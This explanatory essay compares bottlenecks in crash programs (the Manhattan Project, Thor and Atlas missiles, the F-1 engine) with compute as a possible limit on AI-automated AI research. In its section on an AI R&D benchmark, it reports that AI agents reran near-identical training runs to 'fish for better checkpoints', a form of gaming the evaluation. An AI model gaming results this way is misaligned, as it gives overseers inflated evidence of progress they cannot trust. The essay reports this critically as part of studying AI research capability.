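# Production and testing as the slowest step in crash programs, and whether compute plays that part in automated AI research

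## Critical paths, long poles and AI experiments

A crash program is a project that spends heavily, and accepts waste, to finish as early as possible. "Crash" in this sense comes from the "crash dive" of submarine crews in the 1920s. By late 1940 Americans were using it for urgent military work, as when the Army's Signal Corps Laboratories bypassed normal procurement to build eighteen radar sets on a "crash" basis. The best-known crash programs since then produced the atomic bomb, the first long-range missiles, the Saturn V Moon rocket and the COVID-19 vaccines.

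In one view, the speed of a crash program depends on how quickly clever people can solve its problems. Another view holds that design took less time than making a scarce material, flying one test after another, or waiting for enough infections in a trial. The same disagreement now applies to research on artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems do a growing share of the research that goes into their successors, and they write code much faster than people do. But testing a new idea means running it on computer chips, and no company has as many chips as its researchers could use.

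### The critical path

The standard method for finding which steps set the finishing date came out of the chemical industry. In December 1956 DuPont asked Morgan Walker, in its engineering department, to look for a better way to schedule construction. He took the problem to James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand. Kelley and Walker (1959) described the method they developed in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*.

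The planner draws each job in the project as an arrow, joins the arrows to show which jobs must wait for which, and gives each job a duration. A computer then works forward through the diagram to find the earliest moment each job can start, which is when the last of the jobs leading into it has ended. Next it works backward from the project's finishing date to find the latest moment each job can end without delaying the project. If the time between those two moments equals the job's duration, the job is critical, and a delay to it delays the whole project. Any other job has some slack, which Kelley and Walker called float.

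When a project is scheduled to finish as early as possible, its critical jobs form at least one unbroken chain from start to finish. This is the critical path, the longest chain of serial steps, meaning steps that must follow one another. Its length is the shortest time in which the project can finish. Steps that can run at the same time are parallel. According to *The origins of CPM* (Kelley, Walker and Sayer, 1989), the method's inventors called the critical path the "main chain". The current name came from the developers of PERT, a similar method that the US Navy and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton worked out at about the same time. Engineers also use the term "long pole", after the longest pole of a tent, for the step on the critical path that contributes most to the finishing date.

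The first live test of the method was a $10 million chemical plant, which a team of six engineers broke down into 393 construction jobs. DuPont's ordinary schedulers planned the same plant separately. The computer calculated that the project could finish two months earlier than the ordinary estimate at no extra cost, or four months earlier for about 1% more in direct costs, because only about 10% of the jobs were critical and only those needed hurrying. Seven of the 156 deliveries and similar constraints were also critical, and the ordinary schedulers had missed three of them. Kelley and Walker remarked that a manager without this information, if pressed to save four months, would probably quote an enormous price and start an "across-the-board" crash program.

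These savings were hypothetical, since DuPont did not run the project on the team's schedule. Kelley and Walker also acknowledged that the first two months might only have been padding in the original estimate. The finding about the 10% does not depend on whether the savings were real.

Their method also gives each job a "crash duration", the shortest time it can take no matter how much money is spent on it. As planners speed up the critical jobs, other jobs become critical, so the long pole can change partway through a project.

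Scarce resources were harder to handle, because the diagram shows only which jobs need the results of others. In one case the computed schedule required 27 mechanics when the company had 8. Jobs that could have run in parallel had to wait for the same mechanics, and the critical path grew by about 20%. A shortage can therefore lengthen a project even when no job depends on the results of another. If a shortage of computing power slows AI research, this is one way it would do so.

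### Amdahl's law

In a hypothetical project, design takes 6 months, production 18 and testing 6. Each step must finish before the next begins, so the project takes 30 months, and production is the long pole. If design went twice as fast, the project would take 27 months, a saving of 3. Even if design were instantaneous, the saving would be only 6 months.

| Change | Total time | Months saved | Overall speed-up |
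|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 0 | 1.00 |
| Design twice as fast | 27 months | 3 | 1.11 |
| Instant design | 24 months | 6 | 1.25 |
| Production twice as fast | 21 months | 9 | 1.43 |

The general rule comes from computing, and bears the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who presented the argument behind it at a conference in 1967. His concern was how much a program gains from extra processors when some of its steps cannot use them. Let *f* be the fraction of the original time that goes on the part one can speed up, and *s* the factor by which that part gets faster. The whole then gets faster by the factor

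S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

In the example, design takes 6 of the 30 months, so *f* is 0.2. With *s* = 2, S is 1/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 1.11, which shortens the 30 months to 27. As *s* grows without limit, *f/s* approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − f), here 1.25, a limit that depends only on the share of the time that isn't sped up.

Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applied the formula to science and engineering. If AI speeds up 40% of the work ninetyfold, the whole process runs only about 1.65 times as fast. In commercial aviation, prototypes, physical tests, certification and new factories take up much of the time. He guessed that AI could address perhaps 30% of what slows development there, so even a perfect AI would make it at most about 1.4 times as fast. The percentages are illustrations rather than measurements, and he noted that they could change once AI passes some threshold.

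That caveat concerns the law's main weakness as a forecast, which is that it treats the amount of work in every step as fixed. Better designers might choose a product that is easier to make, and so shorten production as well as design, but the formula has no term for that. The fractions also change as steps get faster. If production in the example fell from 18 months to 3, the project would take 15 months, and doubling the speed of design would then save a fifth of the time instead of a tenth.

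### Latency, throughput and the kinds of long pole

Speed can mean latency, which is how long one result takes, or throughput, which is how many results arrive per week. Suppose a test takes four weeks on one machine. A laboratory that buys ten machines gets ten results every four weeks instead of one, so its throughput rises tenfold, but its latency is still four weeks. It can answer ten unrelated questions in four weeks, but ten questions in a chain, where each answer determines what to ask next, take forty weeks and leave nine of the machines idle.

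Extra money usually increases throughput more easily than it reduces latency, so it matters what kind of step the long pole is. In physical projects, it can be at least three kinds of step.

A project may have to accumulate a stock of material, as the builders of the atomic bomb did with uranium and plutonium. The wait is the quantity needed divided by the rate of production. Once a second plant of the same size is running, it doubles the rate and halves the remaining wait.

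In other projects, including much of rocket development, the long pole is a series of tests in which each depends on the last. The total time is the number of rounds multiplied by the time per round, including the time to find out what went wrong and build something better. Extra test stands help only when the engineers already know several things worth testing. Otherwise, to finish sooner, they must shorten each round or learn enough from each one to need fewer.

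Finally, a project may have to wait for a certain number of natural events. A vaccine trial, for example, has to wait until enough participants have caught the disease. Suppose a trial needs 100 cases and one participant in a thousand falls ill each month. With 20,000 participants, it collects 20 cases a month and takes five months. The organisers could halve the wait by doubling the number of participants. A wave of infection that doubled the monthly rate would also halve it, but they can't arrange one.

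### What an AI experiment is

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very large set of numbers. Training means adjusting those numbers step by step until the model does better on examples or tasks. It runs on specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and can take anything from minutes on one chip to months on many.

Most experiments in AI research test a change to how models are trained. A researcher has an idea, say a new way of letting a model learn from its mistakes, and writes the code for it. The researcher then trains a model with the change and usually a second one without it, for comparison. After evaluating both on a set of test problems, the researcher works out whether the difference is real or due to chance, and decides whether to drop the idea, alter it or try it at a larger scale. The largest tests, called near-frontier experiments, are a sizeable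 fraction of the size of the largest current training runs. The researcher needs little computing power to write the code but a lot to train the models.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a programming environment) on this whole cycle. They asked each agent to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training, and compared the results with those of SDPO, a recent technique from a paper the agents had not seen. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. This is enough to run 125 chips for a day or one chip for 125 days, which are the same amount of computing with very different latencies.

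OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced the best result. On a generous reading, its method achieved 35% of the improvement that SDPO gives, but it also made training much slower, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after correcting for that. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents used computing power to repeat nearly identical training runs, which produced no new knowledge but gave chance more opportunities to produce a good score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

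Two newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, still fell short of it. Owen and Bye took this to mean that the agents had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. These are early results on a single task, and Owen and Bye said that recent models score far better than those of a year before would have. But the test shows that a useful experiment takes research judgement as well as chips, meaning skill at choosing which ideas to test and at interpreting the results.

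### Who uses the chips, and who does the research

An AI company uses computing power, or "compute", for three purposes. Experiment compute is used to test research ideas, training compute to train models that the company means to deploy, and inference compute to run trained models for customers or its own staff. Many chips can serve more than one of these purposes, so using them for one often leaves less compute for the others.

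Unlike human researchers, AI systems that do research need inference compute just to think. If a company with a fixed stock of chips doubles its number of AI researchers, it has to take chips from other uses, possibly including the experiments that would test the researchers' ideas.

People use "AI doing AI research" to mean quite different things. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, counts any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. A tool that completes lines of code already meets that definition. The term can also mean full automation, often called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with no human intervention.

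Practice in late 2026 lies in between. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar situation within one company. OpenAI reported in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its staff were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI did not expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many potential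 bottlenecks.

### The question

It is unclear whether experiment compute is the long pole in AI research carried out by AI systems. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argued that doubling the speed at which the Los Alamos physicists thought would not have halved the time to a bomb, but still concluded that AI is speeding up research a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, drew on a study of the AI company Anthropic by the research organisation METR and reported that no bottleneck had yet appeared that would keep progress from accelerating further. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, considered two possible bottlenecks, the fast-growing computing power that the search for better algorithms might need and the time it takes to train each new system.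 The experts at the CSET workshop disagreed on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off, and new data may not resolve the disagreement because they started from different assumptions about how AI research works.

There are three main answers to whether compute sets the pace of automated AI research. The first is that it does, because AI systems can produce ideas and code much faster than anyone can add the chips to test them. The second is that it doesn't, because AI experiments are cheap and easy to repeat, so faster and better researchers will get around a shortage of chips. The third is that the slowest steps are those that more chips cannot shorten, such as a long training run whose result is needed for the next decision.

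## The atomic bomb: waiting for uranium and plutonium

The Manhattan Project was the American crash program that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. General Leslie Groves ran it for the Army. An atomic bomb explodes when enough of a suitable material comes together quickly and its atoms split in a chain reaction. The project used two such materials: uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, and plutonium, which nuclear reactors make from ordinary uranium. Workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the uranium-235, and workers at Hanford, Washington, produced the plutonium. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed the bombs.

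American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb, Little Boy, on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and a plutonium bomb, Fat Man, on Nagasaki three days later. Los Alamos had detonated a plutonium device of the same type in the New Mexico desert on 16 July, in the Trinity test. The uranium bomb's design was ready before its material. The plutonium bomb's material and design were ready within weeks of each other, with the design finished last.

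From the beginning, the project's leaders expected producing uranium and plutonium to be the slow part. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, 1961), an official account of Los Alamos written just after the war, describes large-scale production as the most urgent early task. According to Hawkins, there was little need for detailed work on the explosion until the production problem was on its way to being solved. When Los Alamos opened in 1943, its deadline was to have a bomb ready for production by the time usable amounts of material arrived. If the designers finished before the material arrived, it was partly because their schedule required it.

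### Costs and dates

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the $1.89 billion the project spent up to the end of 1945. Oak Ridge took about 63% of it, Hanford about 21% and Los Alamos about 4%. Wellerstein concluded that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research. Oppenheimer likewise told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

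A project that builds several plants at once pays for all of them but waits only for the slowest one it needs, so these shares of the money can't be read as shares of the time. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, written in April 1945, Groves (1945) explained that the project had committed itself to three major plants in December 1942 because its leaders expected at least one of the methods to fail. It also spent $27 million on plants for heavy water, in case graphite didn't work in the reactors, but never needed heavy water on a large scale. About 73% of all spending went on "plant", which Wellerstein took to mean construction and other start-up costs. Much of that money bought the capacity to keep making bombs after the first few.

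A cheap step can also hold up an expensive project, so only the dates show which step finished last. The design of the plutonium bomb was paid for out of Los Alamos's 4% of the spending, and for much of the last year of the war nobody knew whether it would work.

### Uranium

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically the same, so engineers had to separate the two by their slight difference in weight. Oak Ridge used three methods. In the K-25 plant, pumps pushed a gaseous uranium compound through a long series of porous barriers, which let the lighter molecules through a little more readily. In S-50, a liquid uranium compound sat in tall pipes between a hot surface and a cold one, and the lighter molecules collected at the top. In Y-12, magnets bent the paths of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms followed a tighter curve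 into a separate collector.

In mid-1944 it was doubtful whether any of these efforts would produce a bomb during the war. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) recounts that Y-12 had constant operating problems and that nobody could yet make suitable barriers for K-25. Output rose over the following winter, partly because the plants became more reliable and partly because Colonel Kenneth Nichols scheduled them to work together. Any of the three methods could have done all the enrichment alone, but Nichols sent slightly enriched uranium from S-50 and K-25 to Y-12 for the final stages. Groves's planners had added S-50 only in the summer of 1944, as a feeder for Y-12, and it cost about 1% of the project's budget.

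Little Boy needed 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. In *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, Wellerstein (2025) used declassified records to reconstruct the deliveries to Los Alamos. Average shipments of enriched uranium rose from about 53 grams a day in October 1944 to 340 grams a day between late May and mid-July 1945.

Little Boy was essentially a gun that fired one piece of uranium into another to make a mass large enough to explode. Los Alamos froze its design in February 1945. By 4 March Oak Ridge had shipped about 26 kilograms of enriched uranium, 41% of what the bomb needed. It had shipped the full amount only by 17 July, so the design waited about five months for uranium. In August 1944 Groves had told General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, to expect a uranium bomb by 1 August 1945. The bomb's last components had reached Tinian, the bombers' base in the Pacific,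 by 30 July.

During the five months, the laboratory still had to turn the frozen design into a finished weapon, and some of its measurements needed real uranium. According to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), a history of the project's nuclear measurements, the larger spheres of enriched uranium metal became available at Los Alamos only in April 1945, so this work also had to wait for material. The designers may have been able to finish sooner, since they had little reason to hurry once they were ahead of Oak Ridge.

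### Plutonium

Making plutonium took many steps that had to be done in order. At Hanford, workers loaded small cylinders of uranium, called slugs, into a reactor built from graphite blocks. Neutrons from the chain reaction turned some of the uranium-238 into plutonium over about three months. The slugs then had to sit in storage for several weeks before a chemical plant extracted the plutonium and trucks took it to Los Alamos. Building more reactors increased output, but the first batch still had to go through every step.

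The physicist Enrico Fermi placed the first slug in Hanford's B Reactor on 13 September 1944. Two weeks later the operators brought it to a higher power than any earlier chain reaction had reached. After about three hours the power began to fall, and by the evening of the next day the reactor had shut itself down. It started again the following morning, but the power dropped again. The cause was xenon-135, a neutron-absorbing gas that forms when uranium atoms split. The xenon decayed while the reactor was off, which allowed the reaction to restart.

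DuPont, the chemical company that built Hanford, had put in many more tubes for slugs than the design called for, and some of the scientists had complained that this was too cautious. The operators filled the extra tubes, which made the reaction strong enough to overcome the xenon. The problem still caused a delay of several months, according to the US Department of Energy's *Oak Ridge and Hanford Come Through*. The first slugs came out of B Reactor on Christmas Day, and Los Alamos received its first plutonium from Hanford on 2 February 1945. Two more reactors started up in December and February.

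Plutonium deliveries were tiny until May and then grew quickly. The table compares them with uranium deliveries, using Wellerstein's figures for the nearest available dates. One plutonium core weighed about 6.2 kilograms.

| 1945 | Enriched uranium shipped so far | Little Boy bombs it could fill | Plutonium received so far | Fat Man cores it could fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | 38.7 kg | 0.6 | 0.7 kg | 0.1 |
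| About 20 May | 44.6 kg | 0.7 | 4.5 kg | 0.7 |
| Mid-July | 64.3 kg | 1.0 | 16.2 kg | 2.6 |
| Mid-August | 80.8 kg | 1.3 | 24.3 kg | 3.9 |

Wellerstein also estimated Hanford's monthly output at under 1 kilogram in April, about 7 in May, 5 in June, 7 in July and 13 in August. It was above 20 by October and November. His plutonium figures are approximate because he read them from graphs, and the graph of monthly output was a barely legible microfilm scan. According to the Department of Energy, output rose fivefold from April to May, less than his numbers imply, and grew again in June, when his estimates show a drop.

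### The redesign of summer 1944

While Hanford was still under construction, Los Alamos discovered that Thin Man, its planned plutonium bomb, would not work. Thin Man was a gun-type bomb like Little Boy. In the spring of 1944 a small pilot reactor at Oak Ridge began to supply samples of plutonium, and the physicist Emilio Segrè found that they contained plutonium-240, whose atoms often split without being hit by a neutron. The neutrons they released would set off the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had fully come together, and the bomb would fizzle. Glenn Seaborg, who had discovered plutonium, had warned that this might happen, but Los Alamos could confirm it only once a reactor had produced plutonium to measure. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944.

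The alternative was implosion, in which explosives surround a sphere of plutonium and squeeze it until it is dense enough to explode. The explosives had to push evenly from every side, so Los Alamos had to cast large blocks of them to precise shapes and set off 32 detonators at almost the same instant. Implosion had been a low priority there until late 1943, when the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that faster compression would make it work better and with less material. Oppenheimer now gave implosion "all possible priority", and on 14 August 1944 the laboratory set up one new division to design the bomb and another for its explosives (Carr, 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*).

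The work took longer than Groves had hoped. In August 1944 he told Marshall that implosion weapons might be ready in the second quarter of 1945. The following April he told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that "scientific difficulties" had ended that hope, and that the bomb would need more material than planned and give a weaker explosion for its weight. According to *Trinity* (Bainbridge, 1976), the test director's official report, the detonating system took up so many people that preparations for the test nearly stopped until the end of February 1945. Oppenheimer's laboratory approved a design in March and planned to test it on 4 July. The date moved to 13 July, and then to 16 July after a 30 June meeting at which every division leader gave the earliest date he could meet (Bainbridge, *Final Preparations for Rehearsals and Test*).

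Los Alamos had received enough plutonium for one core by 30 May, nearly seven weeks before Trinity, and enough for both Trinity and the Nagasaki bomb by 27 June. Los Alamos spent some of those seven weeks turning the plutonium into a core. The plutonium for a third core had arrived by about 1 August, and Groves expected to ship that bomb's final components on 12 or 13 August. At that pace, the first core would have been ready around the middle of June, but it probably took longer because the metallurgists had only just learned to work with plutonium. In April Groves had expected to have enough material for a test only in early July, so the planners did not expect much slack either.

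In the last days before Trinity, good explosive castings were scarcer than plutonium. Los Alamos needed two full sets, one for Trinity and one for a trial without plutonium, and many of the castings had air pockets. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives division, spent most of a night opening the pockets with a dental drill and filling them with molten explosive. Groves refused to delay the test past 16 July, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether the bomb worked.

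The design of the plutonium bomb was therefore ready later than the plutonium, but probably by no more than about a month. In Kelley and Walker's terms, plutonium production had a little float, meaning it could have run slightly late without delaying the bomb. If the designers had been much faster, plutonium production would have become the critical job.

### Testing without the material

The shortage also limited which experiments Los Alamos could do. Its scientists ran hundreds of implosion experiments in late 1944 and early 1945, when there was almost no plutonium to spare. They used other metals instead, because they could study how evenly the explosives squeezed a core without setting off a chain reaction. Hawkins listed five ways of observing an implosion, including X-rays and the RaLa method, named after radiolanthanum, a radioactive form of lanthanum.

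The largest stand-in was the trial for which Kistiakowsky had repaired the castings. On 14 July, two days before the real test, the physicist Edward Creutz imploded a full-size copy of the Trinity device with no plutonium in it. It was the first full-scale implosion. The first results suggested that the implosion was too weak to start a chain reaction. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, went through the data over the following hours and concluded that Trinity would probably work. Stand-ins, including the small models on which AI researchers try out ideas, are useful only if people can work out what the results mean for the real thing.

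Los Alamos also rehearsed the Trinity test by exploding about 100 tons of TNT at the test site on 7 May. The stack of TNT contained a tube filled with a dissolved slug from Hanford, so that the scientists could track where the radioactive material went. A stray electrical signal set off the TNT a quarter of a second early and some data was lost, but the rehearsal still helped the scientists calibrate their instruments and prepare for fallout.

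For much of 1944 the laboratory planned to recover the plutonium if the Trinity test failed. *The Origins of Blast Loaded Vessels* (2021) gives the history of Jumbo, a 214-ton steel container built for this purpose that could hold the blast of the conventional explosives. Bainbridge's team also considered hanging the bomb in a tank of water or burying it in sand, which would have taken about 15,000 tons of sand for every ton of explosive. All three methods would have interfered with measurements of the nuclear explosion, which were a main purpose of the test. The laboratory dropped the recovery plan in March 1945. By then Hanford was expected to supply more plutonium, and confidence in the bomb had grown.

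The United States used Little Boy in combat without a full test. *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* (Carr 2020) explains that Los Alamos had tested every component, and that experiments with the Dragon apparatus had shown that the uranium would explode. The Department of Energy adds that enriched uranium was too scarce to use in a test that the physicists thought unnecessary. A test in mid-July would have used up almost everything Oak Ridge had shipped. Wellerstein estimated that enough uranium for another bomb of this type would not have been available until mid-September, so a test would have delayed the weapon's use by about two months.

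### The next bombs

The schedule for bombs after Nagasaki shows how much each design depended on its material. In April Groves expected the second uranium gun bomb before the end of the year and later ones about every sixty days. He hoped for an implosion bomb every ten days from late August. The physicist Norman Ramsey had warned in a laboratory memo that uranium bombs would arrive too rarely to have much military effect. Carr gave this as the reason for pursuing implosion even though the gun already looked reliable.

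On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves (1945) told Marshall that the next implosion bomb would be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. The previous estimate had been 24 August, and he credited four days of the gain to faster manufacture. Since the plutonium was already at Los Alamos, manufacture and transport set the date of this bomb. Hanford's output still limited how many bombs could follow. In August it was about 13 kilograms a month, enough for two cores.

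That rate fits the forecast Groves sent Marshall before Hiroshima. Groves (1945), in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, expected three or four bombs in September, at least five in November and seven in December. One of the September bombs would use uranium in an implosion design. But running Hanford faster also produced more of the isotope that could make a bomb go off too early and give a smaller blast.

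Groves also considered a design that used both uranium and plutonium in one bomb. It would have made the supply go further and slightly increased the number of bombs by mid-October. But changing over after 1 August would have set production back ten days at first, and catching up would have taken about a month. He decided to wait and see what the existing bombs did.

### Would faster physicists have helped?

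To illustrate how a limited supply of computing power holds back AI research, Linch remarked that physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to a bomb. Taken literally, the remark is right about both the uranium and plutonium bombs. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943, about 28 months before Hiroshima. Halving that time would have meant finishing a bomb by mid-1944, when there was far too little material. By early October 1944, Oak Ridge had shipped less than 3 kilograms of enriched uranium, and Hanford had not yet delivered any plutonium. Faster physicists might still have saved some time.

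Finishing the uranium gun's design earlier would have saved no time, because the gun was already waiting for uranium from Oak Ridge. The physicists could have helped only by finding a way to use less uranium per bomb. In replies to readers of his article on the project's costs, Wellerstein noted that after Trinity Oppenheimer proposed turning Little Boy's uranium into several implosion bombs. Groves refused because he wanted the existing bomb out as soon as possible. If Little Boy's 64 kilograms had been enough for three implosion cores, Oak Ridge had shipped enough for two, one to test and one to use, by about 20 May. A uranium bomb could then have been ready roughly two months earlier, if implosion was working by that spring. If the 64 kilograms had been enough for only two cores, the test and combat bombs would have needed all of it, and no time would have been saved. Faster thinking at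 Oak Ridge might have saved more time, as Nichols's feeding schedule suggests, but Linch was writing about the physicists at Los Alamos.

Faster design would have helped the plutonium bomb more than the uranium bomb. Almost exactly a year passed between the abandonment of the plutonium gun and the Trinity test. If the laboratory had done its design work in half the time, it would have finished in January 1945, before the first plutonium arrived from Hanford, and then waited until about the middle of June for a core. Doubling the speed of design would therefore have cut the year to about eleven months, a speed-up of about 1.1 times. Even instantaneous design would have saved no more than that, unless the physicists had also found a way to build the bomb with less plutonium.

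## Missiles and the Saturn V: waiting for tests

The US Air Force had plenty of Thor missiles to test. By December 1958, eleven were standing at Cape Canaveral, Florida, where the Air Force had three launch pads for them. Flight testing was slow because each flight could reveal a fault that engineers had to find and correct before the next missile was worth launching.

Thor was a nuclear missile with a planned range of 1,500 nautical miles. The Air Force developed it alongside Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile. A decade later, NASA built the much larger Saturn V to send astronauts to the Moon and found ways to test it with fewer flights.

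### Why flights follow one another

A long-range rocket works only if all of its many systems work, and nobody can repair them in flight. If a missile has five systems and each works four times out of five, the whole missile works only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

An early failure also hides later ones. Suppose a missile has three faults, which would destroy it after 30, 60 and 90 seconds. The first flight reveals only the first fault. The engineers need three flights to find all the faults and a fourth to show that the missile works. Launching four identical missiles on the same day would still reveal only the first fault.

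After a failed flight the missile is gone, so the engineers have to work out the cause from radioed measurements and any wreckage. They then design a fix and put it into the next missile. A failed AI training run, by contrast, can restart from a saved copy.

### Thor and Atlas

The Thor missile took much longer to test than to design. According to *Thor Rocket*, a short history of the missile, Douglas Aircraft won the contract in December 1955, finished the design in July 1956 and delivered the first missile in October. Douglas had a head start because the engine, guidance and warhead came from the Atlas missile (National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, *Douglas SM-75/PGM-17A Thor*). Flight testing lasted from January 1957 to December 1959.

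The Air Force historian Mark Cleary described the Thor launches in *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 4* and the Atlas launches in *The 6555th, Chapter III, Section 5*. The Federation of American Scientists hosts both. The table covers each missile up to its first full success.

| Missile | Date in 1957 | Days since previous launch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thor 1 | 25 January | – | Oxygen valve failed; missile fell back and exploded on the pad |
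| Thor 2 | 19 April | 84 | Safety officer destroyed it in flight because of a faulty reading |
| Thor 3 | 21 May | 32 | Fuel tank burst five minutes before launch; missile exploded on the pad |
| Thor 4 | 30 August | 101 | Broke in half after 93 seconds |
| Thor 5 | 20 September | 21 | Met all its objectives |
| Atlas 1 | 11 June | – | Lost thrust after about 24 seconds |
| Atlas 2 | 25 September | 106 | Lost thrust after about 32 seconds |
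| Atlas 3 | 17 December | 83 | Complete success |

Thor took nearly eight months to go from its first launch to its first full success, and Atlas took just over six. Some of Thor's delay came from damage to the launch pad, which stood empty for about two months after the first explosion and almost three after the second. A second pad wasn't ready until July.

These Atlas flights destroyed no launch pad, but the intervals between launches were just as long. The San Diego Air & Space Museum's *Atlas Takes Flight and Evens the Score* attributes both failures to overheating and vibration in the propulsion system, which would mean the engineers had not fixed the first fault before flying again. The failed flights still showed them that the missile's tank, half as thick as a dime, held together until the missile blew up.

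Both missiles kept failing after their first success. The sixth Thor lost thrust on 3 October 1957, fell back onto its pad and burned. In the first half of 1959, six of eight Atlas test missiles failed to meet most of their objectives, and Cleary reported that these failures delayed the missile's entry into service by 60 days.

One later fault was in the turbopump, which forces fuel and oxygen into the engine. Thor, Atlas and the Army's rival Jupiter missile all used nearly the same pump. A Thor engine shut down early on 11 October 1957, and two Jupiters failed in November and December. Tests in a vacuum chamber showed that above about 90,000 feet, low air pressure made the pump's lubricating oil foam, and the bearings then failed. Engineers could not have found this fault from a missile that crashed in its first half-minute.

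The Army and the Air Force responded differently, as described in *Findings Resulting from Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government spending for Congress. The Army postponed two Jupiter launches, fitted retainers to hold the bearings in place and flew again on 18 May 1958. That flight succeeded, and none of the next ten Jupiters had a turbopump failure. The Air Force kept flying and made only the repairs it could make at the launch site. It lost two more missiles to turbopump failures, a Thor in August, on what would have been the first flight to the Moon, and an Atlas in September.

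GAO concluded that the Air Force could have avoided both losses. The factory needed about a month to fit the retainers, so missiles due to fly in July or later could have had them without delay. The Air Force had judged the evidence of danger too weak to justify sending the engines back, and it made ten flights in a row without a turbopump failure before the August loss. It disputed GAO's findings and refused to release many of its records, so only part of its reasoning is public.

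### Testing on the ground

Engineers can learn a good deal before a flight from a captive test, in which they fasten a missile to a stand and run its engine at full power. If something breaks, they can usually repair the missile and use it again. A captive test is also easier to repeat than a flight, but it cannot reproduce all the effects of moving through the air and into space.

The Army ran a captive test on every Jupiter before launching it. The Air Force had planned to start captive tests of Thor two months before the first flight. But the test stand was ten months late, partly because the Air Force and its contractor spent months negotiating over who would pay for some of the equipment, and the Air Force moved the first flight up by seven months. It flew Thors for 16 months before it ran a full-length captive test of a complete missile.

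By May 1958 the Air Force had tried to launch 14 Thors. Four exploded on the pad and four completed a full-length flight. The Army had launched eight Jupiters, of which four flew the full length and none exploded on the pad. GAO took this as strong evidence for captive testing, but acknowledged that it could not attribute any particular Thor failure to a lack of such testing. The number of launches was small, and the Army already had a working test stand from earlier missiles.

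The Army also launched its missiles sooner after receiving them. Jupiters usually flew within a month of reaching Cape Canaveral, while 19 Thors launched in 1958 took an average of 137 days. The Army made the latest changes to each missile before shipping it, but the Air Force shipped Thors early and modified them at the Cape. Every time a test led to a change, technicians had to make it on each missile in the large stock already there. A review of eight Thors found an average of 876 recorded jobs per missile, and the project office blamed about three-quarters of them on modifications and changes to instruments.

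The Air Force knowingly gambled on Thor. Its plan called Thor a "maximum risk program", meaning that it would accept unreliable missiles, and a later date for a reliable one, in return for an early demonstration. By that standard the gamble partly worked, since the first full success came only two months after the original plan's date for the first flight. If the Air Force had followed its rule of doing captive tests before flights, the late stand would have kept Thor on the ground until 1958. GAO thought it would have been better to build the stand on time.

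### The F-1 engine

Five F-1 engines powered the Saturn V's first stage, each with about 1.5 million pounds of thrust. The hardest part to get right was the injector, a metal plate that sprayed fuel and liquid oxygen into the combustion chamber through more than 6,000 holes. If the spray burned unevenly, pressure waves could build up in the chamber and destroy the engine within moments, a problem engineers call combustion instability.

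The manufacturer, Rocketdyne, first tried designs based on smaller engines. Instability began by itself 20 times in 44 full-scale firings between January 1959 and May 1960. Scaling up the injector of the H-1, a smaller engine that behaved better, also failed. On 28 June 1962 instability destroyed a complete F-1. NASA's *Stages to Saturn* (2023 online edition) reports that two more engines had been lost by the following January, when the head of NASA's human spaceflight office asked whether to start work on a backup.

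Engineers had no theory good enough to design a stable injector on paper. Wernher von Braun, who ran the NASA center responsible for the Saturn V, wrote that this had forced the industry into "almost a completely empirical approach", and that a solution for one engine usually didn't work for another. Researchers used smaller test chambers, including one with transparent walls, to study how the sprays mixed and burned. These tests helped them choose designs, but they still had to test them at full size.

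Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, counted about 3,200 full-scale tests during the engine's development. About 2,000 of them belonged to Project First, an all-out effort to cure combustion instability that ran from October 1962 to September 1966. That is roughly ten firings a week for four years. By comparison, the Air Force attempted less than one Thor launch a month in the first 16 months of flights. The F-1 engineers tried 14 patterns of injector holes and 15 arrangements of baffles, copper walls that divided the injector's face into compartments. More than 90% of the firings tested two closely related hole patterns, one of which became the final design.

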